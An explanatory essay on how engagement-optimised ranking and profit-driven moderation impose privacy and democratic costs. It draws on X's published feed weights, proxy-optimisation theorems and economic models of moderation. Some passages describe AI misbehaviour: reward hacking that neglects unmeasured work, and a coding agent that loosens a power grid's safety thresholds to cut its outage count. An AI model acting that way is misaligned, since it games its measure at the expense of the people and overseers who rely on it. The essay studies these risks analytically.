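# Privacy and democratic quality as externalities of profit-maximising recommendation and moderation

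## How platforms rank and moderate, and what an externality is

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects and orders the items a person sees on an online service, such as posts on X and Facebook or videos on TikTok and YouTube. Nobody could read everything that other users post in a day, so large platforms use these algorithms to choose what to show each person. The algorithm tries to maximise a formula called an objective function. On most social platforms, this formula measures engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. Other algorithms do much of the moderation, which means deciding whether to remove, demote, label or leave up content, including advertisements.

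Critics argue that this arrangement leaves out costs to people whose losses the formula does not measure. Two of these costs are the loss of privacy and damage to democratic life. Economists call such costs externalities and have some standard remedies for them. People disagree about how large the costs are and who should correct them.

### How a feed comes together

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides moderation and ranking into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. Second, it selects candidates from a pool that can run to billions of items, using little computation on each because it cannot examine them all in depth. Third, it scores each candidate. Finally, it reorders the candidates for secondary reasons such as variety.

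The social network X offers an unusually detailed public view of this, because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. (As Twitter, it was also the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*) In the notes to the code, X (2026) describes what happens when a user opens the app. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network for posts that match the user's past behaviour. A neural network then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the version from August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds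 up the results:

Score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + w₃ × P(action₃) + …

It sorts the candidates by score and keeps the top ones. Likes and replies have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article on the August release, lists many of the weights. The table below applies six of them to two posts and one reader. Post A is a photograph of a restored bridge, and Post B is a sarcastic attack on a politician. The weights are from X, but the probabilities are hypothetical.

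| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
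| **Score** | | | **0.101** | | **0.203** |

Post B ranks first with twice the score. This reader is less than half as likely to like it, twice as likely to press "not interested" and ten times as likely to report it, but its expected replies outweigh all of that.

X's weights multiply the probability that one viewer will act on a post, not the number of people who have already done so. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be very large to affect the order. When the weights came out, some people divided the report weight by the like weight (234 / 0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov recounts that X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this.

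X makes several adjustments after adding up the score. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow the author (Post B would drop to 0.153 and still rank higher), and it marks down the second and third posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen. The weights also change from month to month. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the early December 2026 release, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. Using those two weights in the table narrows the gap between the posts but does not change their order.

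X differs from other platforms mostly in what it has disclosed. *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum to score a page of results, and Moehring and colleagues cite disclosures from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that describe similar predictions. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly, but someone must still decide beforehand how much each past action was worth, because the network learns from those values.

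### Moderation as a cutoff

Automated moderation also starts from a prediction. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, scores each post between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be, say, spam. The platform picks a cutoff and acts on every post that scores above it.

Any cutoff produces some mistakes. Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 are spam. A cutoff of 0.9 might catch 60 of them and remove 10 innocent posts, while a cutoff of 0.5 might catch 90 and remove 200 innocent posts. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the score s is an accurate probability that a post is bad, removing the post has an expected harm of (1 − s) × R, where R is the harm of removing an innocent post, and leaving it up has an expected harm of s × L, where L is the harm of leaving up a bad one. Removal does less expected harm when s is greater than R / (R + L), so the cutoff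 is 0.5 if the two harms are equal and 0.1 if a missed scam does nine times as much harm as a wrongful removal.

The cutoff therefore depends heavily on whose losses are included in R and L. A company that also counted the savings that victims lose to the scam would choose a lower cutoff than one that counts only its own lost advertising and departing users.

X's code contains a version of this choice. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X checks posts from strangers with a spam classifier designed to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more false alarms. For posts from accounts the reader follows, X skips 26 of its checks, on the reasoning that a false alarm there would hide something the reader had asked for. A post can therefore reach the account's followers and nobody else. X blanked out several of the actual cutoffs before publishing the code, according to *What's missing*,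 an anonymous guide to it.

### From engagement to revenue

Most large social platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising. People who spend more time on the app see more advertisements, and their activity also produces data that helps the company target advertisements better. Moehring and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle and add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

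Moderation also affects advertising revenue, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside violent or hateful material. X's software divides ranked posts into those that are safe for brands and those that are not, and places advertisements only among the safe ones. A post can therefore draw hundreds of replies without an advertisement next to it, and removing posts can protect revenue even when it lowers engagement.

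The platform thus optimises engagement as a measurable proxy for profit. It is a fairly good proxy. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, the account of a 2020 workshop, points out that subscription services and public broadcasters use engagement too, since a system that produces none is one that nobody uses. But profit also depends on what advertisers will pay, what moderation costs, and whether users still use the platform next year.

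Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people, as they scrolled through their video feed, how well the last video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, and Meta added its predictions to the ranking formula. In a test with more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The older formula had been losing some satisfaction and some engagement, so the two do not always conflict. However, Meta surveyed only people who were watching the videos, so the result does not show how the change affected anyone else.

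### Externalities and internalities

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to a decision and that the decision-maker does not count. For example, a tannery upstream of a fishery might earn €100 from one more batch of hides, while killing €150 worth of fish. The tannery's owner runs the batch because the fishery bears the loss, and the two businesses together end up €50 poorer. The social optimum, the outcome someone would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses, is not to run the batch. If the damage were only €60, the social optimum would be to run it, even after counting the harm to the fishery.

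On a platform, the losses fall in three different places.

Some of the harms fall on the user. A person who meant to look for five minutes, stays for an hour and regrets it is worse off because of their own choice. Economists call this an internality, a harm that people impose on themselves through choices they would not endorse on reflection. No third party is harmed, so the case for intervening has to rest on the claim that the choice poorly reflected the person's interests.

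Other externalities fall on fellow users. If angry posts rank well, some users will write angrier posts, and everybody's feed gets worse, including the feeds of people who never click on angry posts. The users who write them don't take this harm into account, but the platform does in part, because disgusted users may leave and reduce its advertising revenue.

The remaining losses fall on people who do not use the platform. A company may infer facts about them from their friends' address books, and they live under governments that other people elected after reading the feed. They cannot lower engagement by closing an account or ignoring the feed, so their displeasure reduces the company's profit only if a court, a regulator or an advertiser takes up their cause.

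### Why a long session need not mean a satisfied user

Internalities undermine an easy defence of the ranking formula, namely that people click on what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

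Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The user looks at items one after another, and four quantities govern what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
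- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything. The paper calls this "moreishness".

Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to tempt system 1. A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p):

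Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 never opens the app.

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user looks at five items and gains 5. At p = 0.5 the user looks at six items and gains 4, at p = 0.8 nine items and gains 1, and at p = 5/6 ten items and gains nothing. If p rises any further, the user quits, and engagement drops straight from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than staying away.

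If p returns to zero and q rises to 0.9, the content holds system 2's interest for longer. The session again lasts ten items, but the user now gains 10. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell the two cases apart. The platform in this model wants users to be happy and does not try to profit at their expense, but it still goes wrong because it treats behaviour as evidence of preference.

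Higher engagement can also be a good sign in the model. In another of its examples, more tempting content is also more valuable, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. The model also assumes that users can forecast what a visit will do for them. Someone who underestimated p would do worse than the model allows, and would keep opening the app even though the visits left them worse off.

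There is some evidence of the same split outside the model. Moehring and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn mostly from those.

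Users can push back against a recommendation algorithm, but it takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who tries to steer the algorithm by refusing tempting content. If tempting content holds the user for ten items and preferred content for five, the user has to refuse the tempting content more than half the time before the algorithm does better by offering the preferred content.

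### Privacy, democratic quality and the click log

Privacy loss here means the harm to a person from what a platform learns about them. The measurable part is leaked information, which is how much the platform's error in estimating the person's traits shrinks once it has the data, whoever supplied them. The other part is how much the person minds, or what others could do with the knowledge. These traits can include ones the person never disclosed. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's reading of X's code, describes a step that guesses a viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score to the guess.

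Democratic quality is how well citizens can inform themselves, disagree peacefully, take part in politics and hold those in power to account. It is a property of a whole population and changes over months or years.

A click log records who saw which item and what they did next. It does not record the loss of privacy when a platform infers something about a person, because the inference happens on the company's machines without the person doing anything. That person may not even have an account, since data about one person can reveal facts about another. If the inference affects the ranking score at all, it probably improves it, because a platform that knows more about its readers can predict their clicks better.

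Democratic quality is missing for a different reason. Suppose a false rumour about polling hours spreads through a town. One reader opens and shares it, and the platform logs two positive signals. The reader's neighbour, who has no account, hears the rumour in person and stays at home on election day. Partnership on AI describes the general difficulty as a gap between the concepts people care about and the low-level data that a recommender receives. It is much easier to establish whether an article led to a share than whether it contributed to healthy public discussion. Surveys such as Meta's close part of the gap for the people who answer them. To learn about the neighbour, a researcher would have to look outside the platform's data, by checking turnout records or interviewing people.

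## The case that a single objective sacrifices whatever it leaves out

A ranking formula that raises engagement but has no term for privacy or democratic quality may reduce both rather than leave them unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical argument for why this can happen. If the things people value all draw on one limited resource, an algorithm can increase the ones it counts by reducing the ones it ignores, and it will do so if it optimises hard enough.

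### The model

In the model, the principal is a person or company that cares about several features of the world, called attributes. Each attribute is a number, and the principal's total value, U, goes up whenever any attribute goes up.

The attributes compete for a shared resource, such as users' time. A function C gives the amount of the resource that a state of the world uses, minus the amount available, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. C increases with every attribute, so once the resource has run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lower bound.

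The principal cannot change the world directly and relies on an optimiser, which could be a ranking algorithm. The optimiser maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. It changes the world gradually and may take any route, but the model assumes it eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who cares about the omitted attributes but leaves them out because they are hard to specify or measure. With an externality, the company may not care about the omitted attributes at all. The proofs still hold in that case because they don't depend on why the attributes were omitted. So U can stand for value to everyone affected, and the state with the highest possible U is then the social optimum.

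### Why an omitted value falls to its minimum

By Theorem 1, if the state of the world settles at a final point, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there.

To prove this, suppose the proxy counts ad revenue but omits community well-being, and the optimiser settles at a point where well-being is still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would free a little of the shared resource, which could go towards more ad revenue. This new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the optimiser would not have stopped at the old one.

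The proof holds however much people care about well-being. Even if they valued it a thousand times as much as revenue, the optimiser would still sacrifice it for more revenue, because the proxy does not include well-being.

Theorem 1 does not imply that the final state is bad, because having every omitted attribute at its minimum may be tolerable if those minimums are high enough.

### Four values in one feed

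Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to content recommendation. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Because of the squaring, each increase in an attribute takes up more of that limit than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15.

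Suppose every lower bound is zero and the feed starts in chronological order, with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). The squares add up to 100 and the total value is 16. The company tells its algorithm to maximise the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one route the algorithm could take.

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
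|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises in every row. Total value also rises until (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, and then falls below its starting value. If the company had counted only ad revenue, the algorithm would have ended at (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total value of 10.

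The first trades of diversity for revenue increase total value. At the start, revenue is at 1 and diversity is at 7, so moving a unit of the resource from diversity to revenue raises revenue by seven times as much as it lowers diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value of an attribute per unit of resource its sensitivity. The sensitivity of the attributes counted in the objective falls as they grow, while that of the omitted attributes rises as they shrink. The sensitivities are equal when revenue and diversity are both at 5, and every trade after that loses value.

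This is also why a company could misread its own tests. If it measured all four values at the start and again at the second row, it would see both the proxy and total value rise, and might reasonably conclude that the proxy was a good guide. It would have no warning of the turn at 5. The last step in the table adds 0.1 to the proxy but cuts total value by nearly 2.

The size of the loss depends on the lower bounds. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4, the algorithm would end near (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), with a total of 19.7, which is almost as good as the optimum. With a lower bound of 1, the total would end at 16, the same as at the start.

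The number of omitted values matters too. An algorithm that counted everything except well-being would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). The total, 17.3, is higher than at the starting point, but well-being has fallen to zero. If one group received all the revenue, quality and diversity while another bore the loss of well-being, the second group would be worse off despite the higher total.

### When the loss has no limit

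In the feed example, no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2 covers cases where attributes can fall much further, and gives the condition under which optimising *any* incomplete proxy eventually makes outcomes arbitrarily bad.

The condition is that, for every level of total value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. When the condition holds, optimising a fixed proxy pushes total value below u, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. When the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised along some route without pushing total value below u.

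The following case does not meet the condition. Revenue and well-being can add up to at most 10, and total value is their sum. An algorithm that optimises only for revenue could raise it to a million while well-being fell to −999,990, and total value would still be 10. People in this example will always trade a unit of one for a unit of the other, however little well-being is left.

For most people, each further unit of revenue is worth less than the last, and each further unit of lost well-being hurts more. Suppose the value of each unit of revenue halves, starting at 0.5, while the harm from each unit of lost well-being doubles, starting at 1. After ten units have moved from well-being to revenue, the revenue has added slightly less than 1 to the total and the lost well-being has subtracted 1,023. This case meets the condition, and the total keeps falling until well-being reaches its lower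 bound.

Democratic quality plausibly behaves like this. A country can absorb a slightly less informed electorate, but losing the ability to remove a government would be far worse than many small losses of information combined. No platform can earn unlimited revenue, though, so Theorem 2 is better evidence of the direction a fixed proxy leads than of how far a real feed will go.

### Counting everything at the wrong rates

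One objection to the model is that real formulas rarely ignore a value completely. X's formula, for instance, gives some weight to users' displeasure through negative weights on blocks and reports. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also studies when maximising a proxy does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the original result insightful but thinks it considers too few kinds of proxy. A formula could include every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

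Cross and colleagues then show that a proxy can include every attribute and still lead to a bad state. Suppose the set of possible states is bounded, and its frontier, the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another, contains a state with low total value. Then there is a proxy that goes up with *every* attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates, and so leads to a state at least that bad.

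In the four-value feed, for example, if the proxy counts all four values but gives ad revenue three times the weight of the others, the algorithm ends with a total of 17.3, which is better than the starting point. At ten times the weight, it ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 12.8, which is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they do not estimate how often a company would choose one. Their result depends on the shape of the frontier. Still, the result weakens the reply that a platform is safe because its formula has a term for everything.

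### Teachers, contracts and vases

Economists worked out a version of this argument for human employees decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone who does several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

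Suppose a school can measure test preparation accurately and cannot measure classroom discussion at all. The best bonus for an extra hour of test preparation is then:

Bonus = value of an hour of preparation − (value of an hour of discussion × hours of discussion displaced)

The measured task crowds out the unmeasured one only when the two compete for the teacher's effort. Suppose an hour of preparation, which is measured, is worth €10, and an hour of discussion, which is not, is worth €12. If each hour of preparation displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus is €4 per hour of preparation (€10 minus half of €12). If it displaces a whole hour, the same calculation gives −€2, and the school does better to pay a flat salary. If preparation makes discussion easier, and each hour of it adds a quarter of an hour of discussion, the best bonus is €13.

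Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why strong incentives are rarer inside companies than economists had expected. Electronics manufacturers, for example, tend to employ their own salespeople where individual sales are hard to measure, and use independent agents elsewhere.

A flat salary works for teachers because most of them do some teaching without a bonus. A ranking algorithm has no motives of its own, so a platform that removed the algorithm's objective would have no ranking. The platform could only weaken or change the objective.

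Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the economists' model to AI agents that still give some weight to the real goal after training. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far measurement, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent puts too little effort, though not necessarily none, into whatever isn't measured. Suppose two parts of a task are equally valuable, only one is measurable, and the quality of each part grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50–50, but the agent spends only 20% of its effort on the unmeasured part at λ = 0.5, and 1% at λ = 0.9. As λ approaches 1, the share goes to zero, as in Theorem 1. A ranking formula is at λ = 1 for anything it omits. The company that runs it is probably below 1, because its staff also write moderation rules and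 sometimes step in when the feed shows something embarrassing.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that even a careful company could write a formula with nothing missing. It compares the task to writing a complete contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot think of every contingency, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court could not verify some of the facts. Designers of AI systems face similar limits, and the paper calls the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

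Human contracts work reasonably well despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying someone to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the mover walks around it even though the contract does not mention vases, because the law, reputation and conscience fill the gap. A robot rewarded for moving boxes but not penalised for breaking vases will knock the vase over. Similarly, an editor whose contract mentions only circulation would not normally print the wrong polling hours to sell more papers. A ranking algorithm that maximises predicted replies has no such constraints unless someone builds them in.

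### Which conditions real feeds meet

The argument holds only if the values compete, the algorithm optimises hard, and the values left out of the objective do not in turn affect those included in it. Real feeds meet these conditions to different degrees.

Values compete for space and time. Only one post can be at the top of a screen, and someone who spends ten minutes on a quarrel has ten fewer for local news. But improving one value doesn't always reduce another. When Meta revised its Reels ranking after surveying users, low ratings became less common and engagement rose. The model allows for this because a poorly tuned feed wastes some of the shared resource, and better tuning can improve every value until that waste is gone. Some values may also support each other even after that, like preparation and discussion in the last version of the school example. If people enjoy sharing accurate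 news, an algorithm that maximises shares will spread some of it.

Privacy competes with engagement because inferring users' traits improves the platform's predictions, not because privacy takes up space on a screen. The proof of Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect the platform to infer traits that do not help it predict clicks or sell advertisements.

Strong optimisation is the most doubtful condition. Both theorems describe what happens in the long run under a fixed proxy. A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, its predictions are often wrong, and companies revise their formulas every few months. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the proxy can prevent the losses. But people who write posts also learn what ranks well, so posts shift towards what the formula rewards even when the software stays the same. A researcher would need to measure the omitted values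 to find out whether a real feed is nearer the second row of the table or the fifth.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about strong optimisation without assuming a shared resource. They model an agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that manages a power grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

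Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe score must contain. This limit is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. If describing one outcome takes a terabyte and the agent needs a million alternatives, the designer has to supply a million terabytes. The main version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is too pessimistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that even then the requirement would usually remain enormous.

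In their model, an agent that acts at random is fairly safe, because it takes competence to do great harm. They also prove that, for some suitable proxy, limited optimisation beats random behaviour, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". This matches the first three rows of the table. Today's feeds, which rank existing posts, are much closer to limited optimisation than an agent that can rewrite a power grid's software. The result makes limited optimisation of engagement easier to defend, but it also suggests that giving the same objective to a more capable system is riskier.

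The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that lowering an omitted value never lowers a counted one. Suppose instead that unhappy users and advertisers leave, so that ad revenue cannot exceed twice community well-being. An algorithm that counts only revenue now stops with revenue at 8.9 and well-being at 4.5, for a total of 13.4 instead of 10. It preserves some well-being without measuring it. Engagement quality and diversity still fall to zero because they have no such link to revenue in this example.

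A company can strengthen links of this kind by rewarding the algorithm for more of what the company cares about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to selling a firm to its manager, who then gains or loses from every decision. They note that Facebook had acknowledged that chasing short-term clicks could damage long-term engagement, and suggest "selling" Facebook to its news feed algorithms by giving them the broad set of values that matter to its users and advertisers. An algorithm with that objective would account for any harm that eventually cost Facebook money, but not for the harm to the neighbour without an account who missed the election.

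## The case that profit already disciplines platforms, tested on moderation

The case for leaving platforms alone rests on the fact that many harms eventually cost them money. Users who repeatedly meet abuse can quit, advertisers can spend elsewhere, and a company with a bad reputation may struggle to win either group back. A platform that hopes to be profitable in ten years therefore has a reason to limit these harms today, even if its ranking formula omits them.

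The history of moderation gives this view some support. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) notes that Friendster, a social network, banned hateful and misleading posts in 2003, well before any government threatened regulation. Users also leave platforms whose rules they find too strict or too lax. Sign-ups to Gab, a network popular with the far right, soared around the time that larger platforms suspended Donald Trump. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, people who expected looser moderation moved to Mastodon. Advertisers also reacted to the purchase. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, classified Twitter as high-risk, and several luxury brands paused their campaigns or left.

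### When the company's own losses are enough

Suppose a platform is deciding whether to remove an abusive post that has drawn many angry replies. Removal would cost the company $3 in lost engagement and $1 in staff time. It would also keep some advertisers from leaving, which is worth $2.50 to the company, and spare people outside the platform $4 of harm. The company would lose $1.50 by removing the post, so it leaves the post up, even though removal would produce a net gain of $2.50 for the company and those people combined.

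If the departing advertisers are instead worth $5, the company gains $1 by removing the post, and does so without considering outsiders. The table adds a third case, in which the post is a video documenting a war crime.

| Effect of removal | Abusive post | Same post, angrier advertisers | Video of a war crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost engagement | −$3.00 | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Staff time | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
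| Advertisers kept | +$2.50 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| **Company's total** | **−$1.50** | **+$1.00** | **+$1.00** |
| Outsiders | +$4.00 | +$4.00 | −$3.00 |
| **Everyone's total** | **+$2.50** | **+$5.00** | **−$2.00** |

Profit protects outsiders only to the extent that advertisers and users dislike the content that harms those outsiders. When advertisers do not want to appear beside a video that documents abuses, the company removes it and the public loses evidence. Something similar happened when YouTube's moderation algorithms erased documentation of human rights violations in Syria's civil war, as ProMarket notes.

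### Two experiments on Twitter

*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) treats moderation as a decision about product quality. The platform also sets a price, which is the number of advertisements users see per minute of content. Removing more hate speech makes some users willing to tolerate more advertisements and drives others away. The platform keeps removing posts until the extra advertising revenue no longer covers the extra cost. Because moderation is expensive, it can be profitable only if it makes at least some users more active.

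To test this, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,148 hateful tweets in the summer of 2020. Nearly all contained a slur about disability, and the rest used a term that denies the Holocaust. Jiménez-Durán randomly chose whether to report each tweet to Twitter the day after it appeared. Reporting made Twitter 66% more likely to remove a tweet, but removals were so rare that the increase was only 1.4 percentage points.

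Most of the tweets were replies. Over the next three weeks, the people who had received the reported replies spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or ten minutes a week, than those in the comparison group. Among people whom the replies had actually attacked, the increase was 13%. The users who posted the hateful tweets became neither less active nor detectably less hateful. Twitter therefore seems to have gained user time overall.

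The effect is surprisingly large for such a mild intervention. Jiménez-Durán could link only about 8% of the reports to a removal or to a notice from Twitter that it had found a violation. If the other reports changed nothing, the people in those few cases must have more than doubled their activity. Twitter probably punished more accounts than it disclosed, but the estimate still deserves some caution. Jiménez-Durán also inferred time spent from the number of tweets and likes, and did not observe advertising revenue.

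Even if moderation pays, the most profitable amount may not be the best amount for users. Suppose ten people use a platform that shows everyone the same number of advertisements. A cleaner feed is worth $2 a week to each of nine loyal users and 20 cents to the tenth, who is close to quitting. If the company wants to keep all ten, it can add only as many advertisements as the tenth will tolerate, which earns it 20 cents per person, or $2 in total. It will therefore not spend $5 on a clean-up worth $18.20 to users. If the tenth user instead gained $2 and the others 20 cents each, the company could earn up to $20 from a clean-up worth only $3.80 to users. Economic theory alone cannot determine whether a platform will moderate too little or too much.

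Jiménez-Durán's second experiment tested for such an error. About 3,000 American Twitter users were told that Twitter acted against either 3.6% or 9.1% of hateful tweets. Both figures were true, under different definitions of hate speech. Each person then stated how much they would have to be paid to give up social media for a week. If Twitter moderated too little for its users' taste, those who had heard the higher figure should have valued social media more. The two groups' averages were almost identical, at $33.70 and $33.60.

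This is some evidence that Twitter's moderation of hate speech was about right for its users. However, the typical participant had believed that Twitter acted against 36% of hateful tweets, so both groups learned that moderation was laxer than they had thought. The survey also measured only users' interests. Jiménez-Durán concludes that Twitter's policy could maximise both profit and welfare "if out-of-platform externalities are small". They may not be small, given evidence cited by ProMarket that a German law requiring faster removal of illegal posts reduced hate crimes in the places most exposed to online hate.

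### Advertisers who care and users who don't

Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a platform whose only income comes from advertisers. Some of its content is unsafe, meaning it could embarrass a brand but is not clearly illegal. The platform chooses what share of this content to remove and how much to charge for advertisements. Removal reassures advertisers. It also attracts users if they dislike unsafe content and repels them if they enjoy it.

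Several quantities govern the platform's choice:

- λ is an advertiser's loss from appearing on a platform full of unsafe content.
- φ is what users get from unsafe content, which is negative if they dislike it.
- r is what an advertiser earns from reaching users.
- u is the value of safe content to users.
- γ is how much each advertisement annoys them.
- c is the cost of moderation.

If λ is no greater than r × φ, the platform removes nothing, because the audience that unsafe content brings in is worth more to advertisers than their reputations. Otherwise, up to the point where it removes everything:

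Share removed = k(ru − k) / (2c(1 + γr) − k²), where k = λ − rφ

The table applies the model to three cases, with u = r = 0.9 and γ = c = 0.5. The social optimum here includes the gains and losses of the platform, its advertisers and its users, and the platform still sets the price of advertising.

| Who dislikes unsafe content? | λ | φ | Platform removes | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers and users | 0.2 | −0.2 | 13% | 39% |
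| Advertisers only; users are indifferent | 0.4 | 0 | 13% | 4% |
| Advertisers only; users mildly enjoy it | 0.4 | 0.05 | 12% | 0% |

The platform does almost the same thing in all three cases, but it removes far too little in the first and too much in the others.

In the first case, users and advertisers have what Madio and Quinn call congruent preferences. Every user would benefit from a cleaner feed, but users don't pay, so the platform profits from that benefit only if it attracts more users. A cleaner platform also attracts more advertisers, but the additional advertisements put some users off, which further reduces the gain from cleaning up.

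When only advertisers object to unsafe content, removing it raises advertising revenue, but users just see more advertisements. The platform counts the revenue and largely ignores users' annoyance at the extra advertisements. When users enjoy the unsafe content, removal also takes away something they like. Some people would say that a planner should not count the enjoyment of, for example, hateful jokes. If the planner ignores that enjoyment, a platform whose users enjoy unsafe content can also remove too little, provided that advertisers lose little from appearing beside it.

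The model also complicates the argument that users can discipline platforms by quitting. When two platforms compete for the same users, stronger competition makes them moderate more only if users' dislike of unsafe content exceeds half of γ × λ. Below that threshold, competition makes moderation laxer, because a safer platform fills up with advertisements, which drive its users to the other one.

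### Advertising and subscriptions

Madio and Quinn contrast their work with a model by Liu and colleagues, in which the platform may charge users instead of advertisers. Each user has a level of extremeness between 0 and 1 and dislikes reading anything more extreme than their own posts. Users get a benefit from posting equal to α times their extremeness, and a fixed benefit v from reading. The platform deletes every post more extreme than a cutoff, and the users who wrote those posts leave.

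Let v = 0.25 and α = 0.2. The three possible cutoffs are then:

| Who chooses the cutoff? | Cutoff | Share of users removed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising-funded platform | 0.71 | 29% |
| Planner seeking the social optimum | 0.61 | 39% |
| Subscription platform | 0.41 | 59% |

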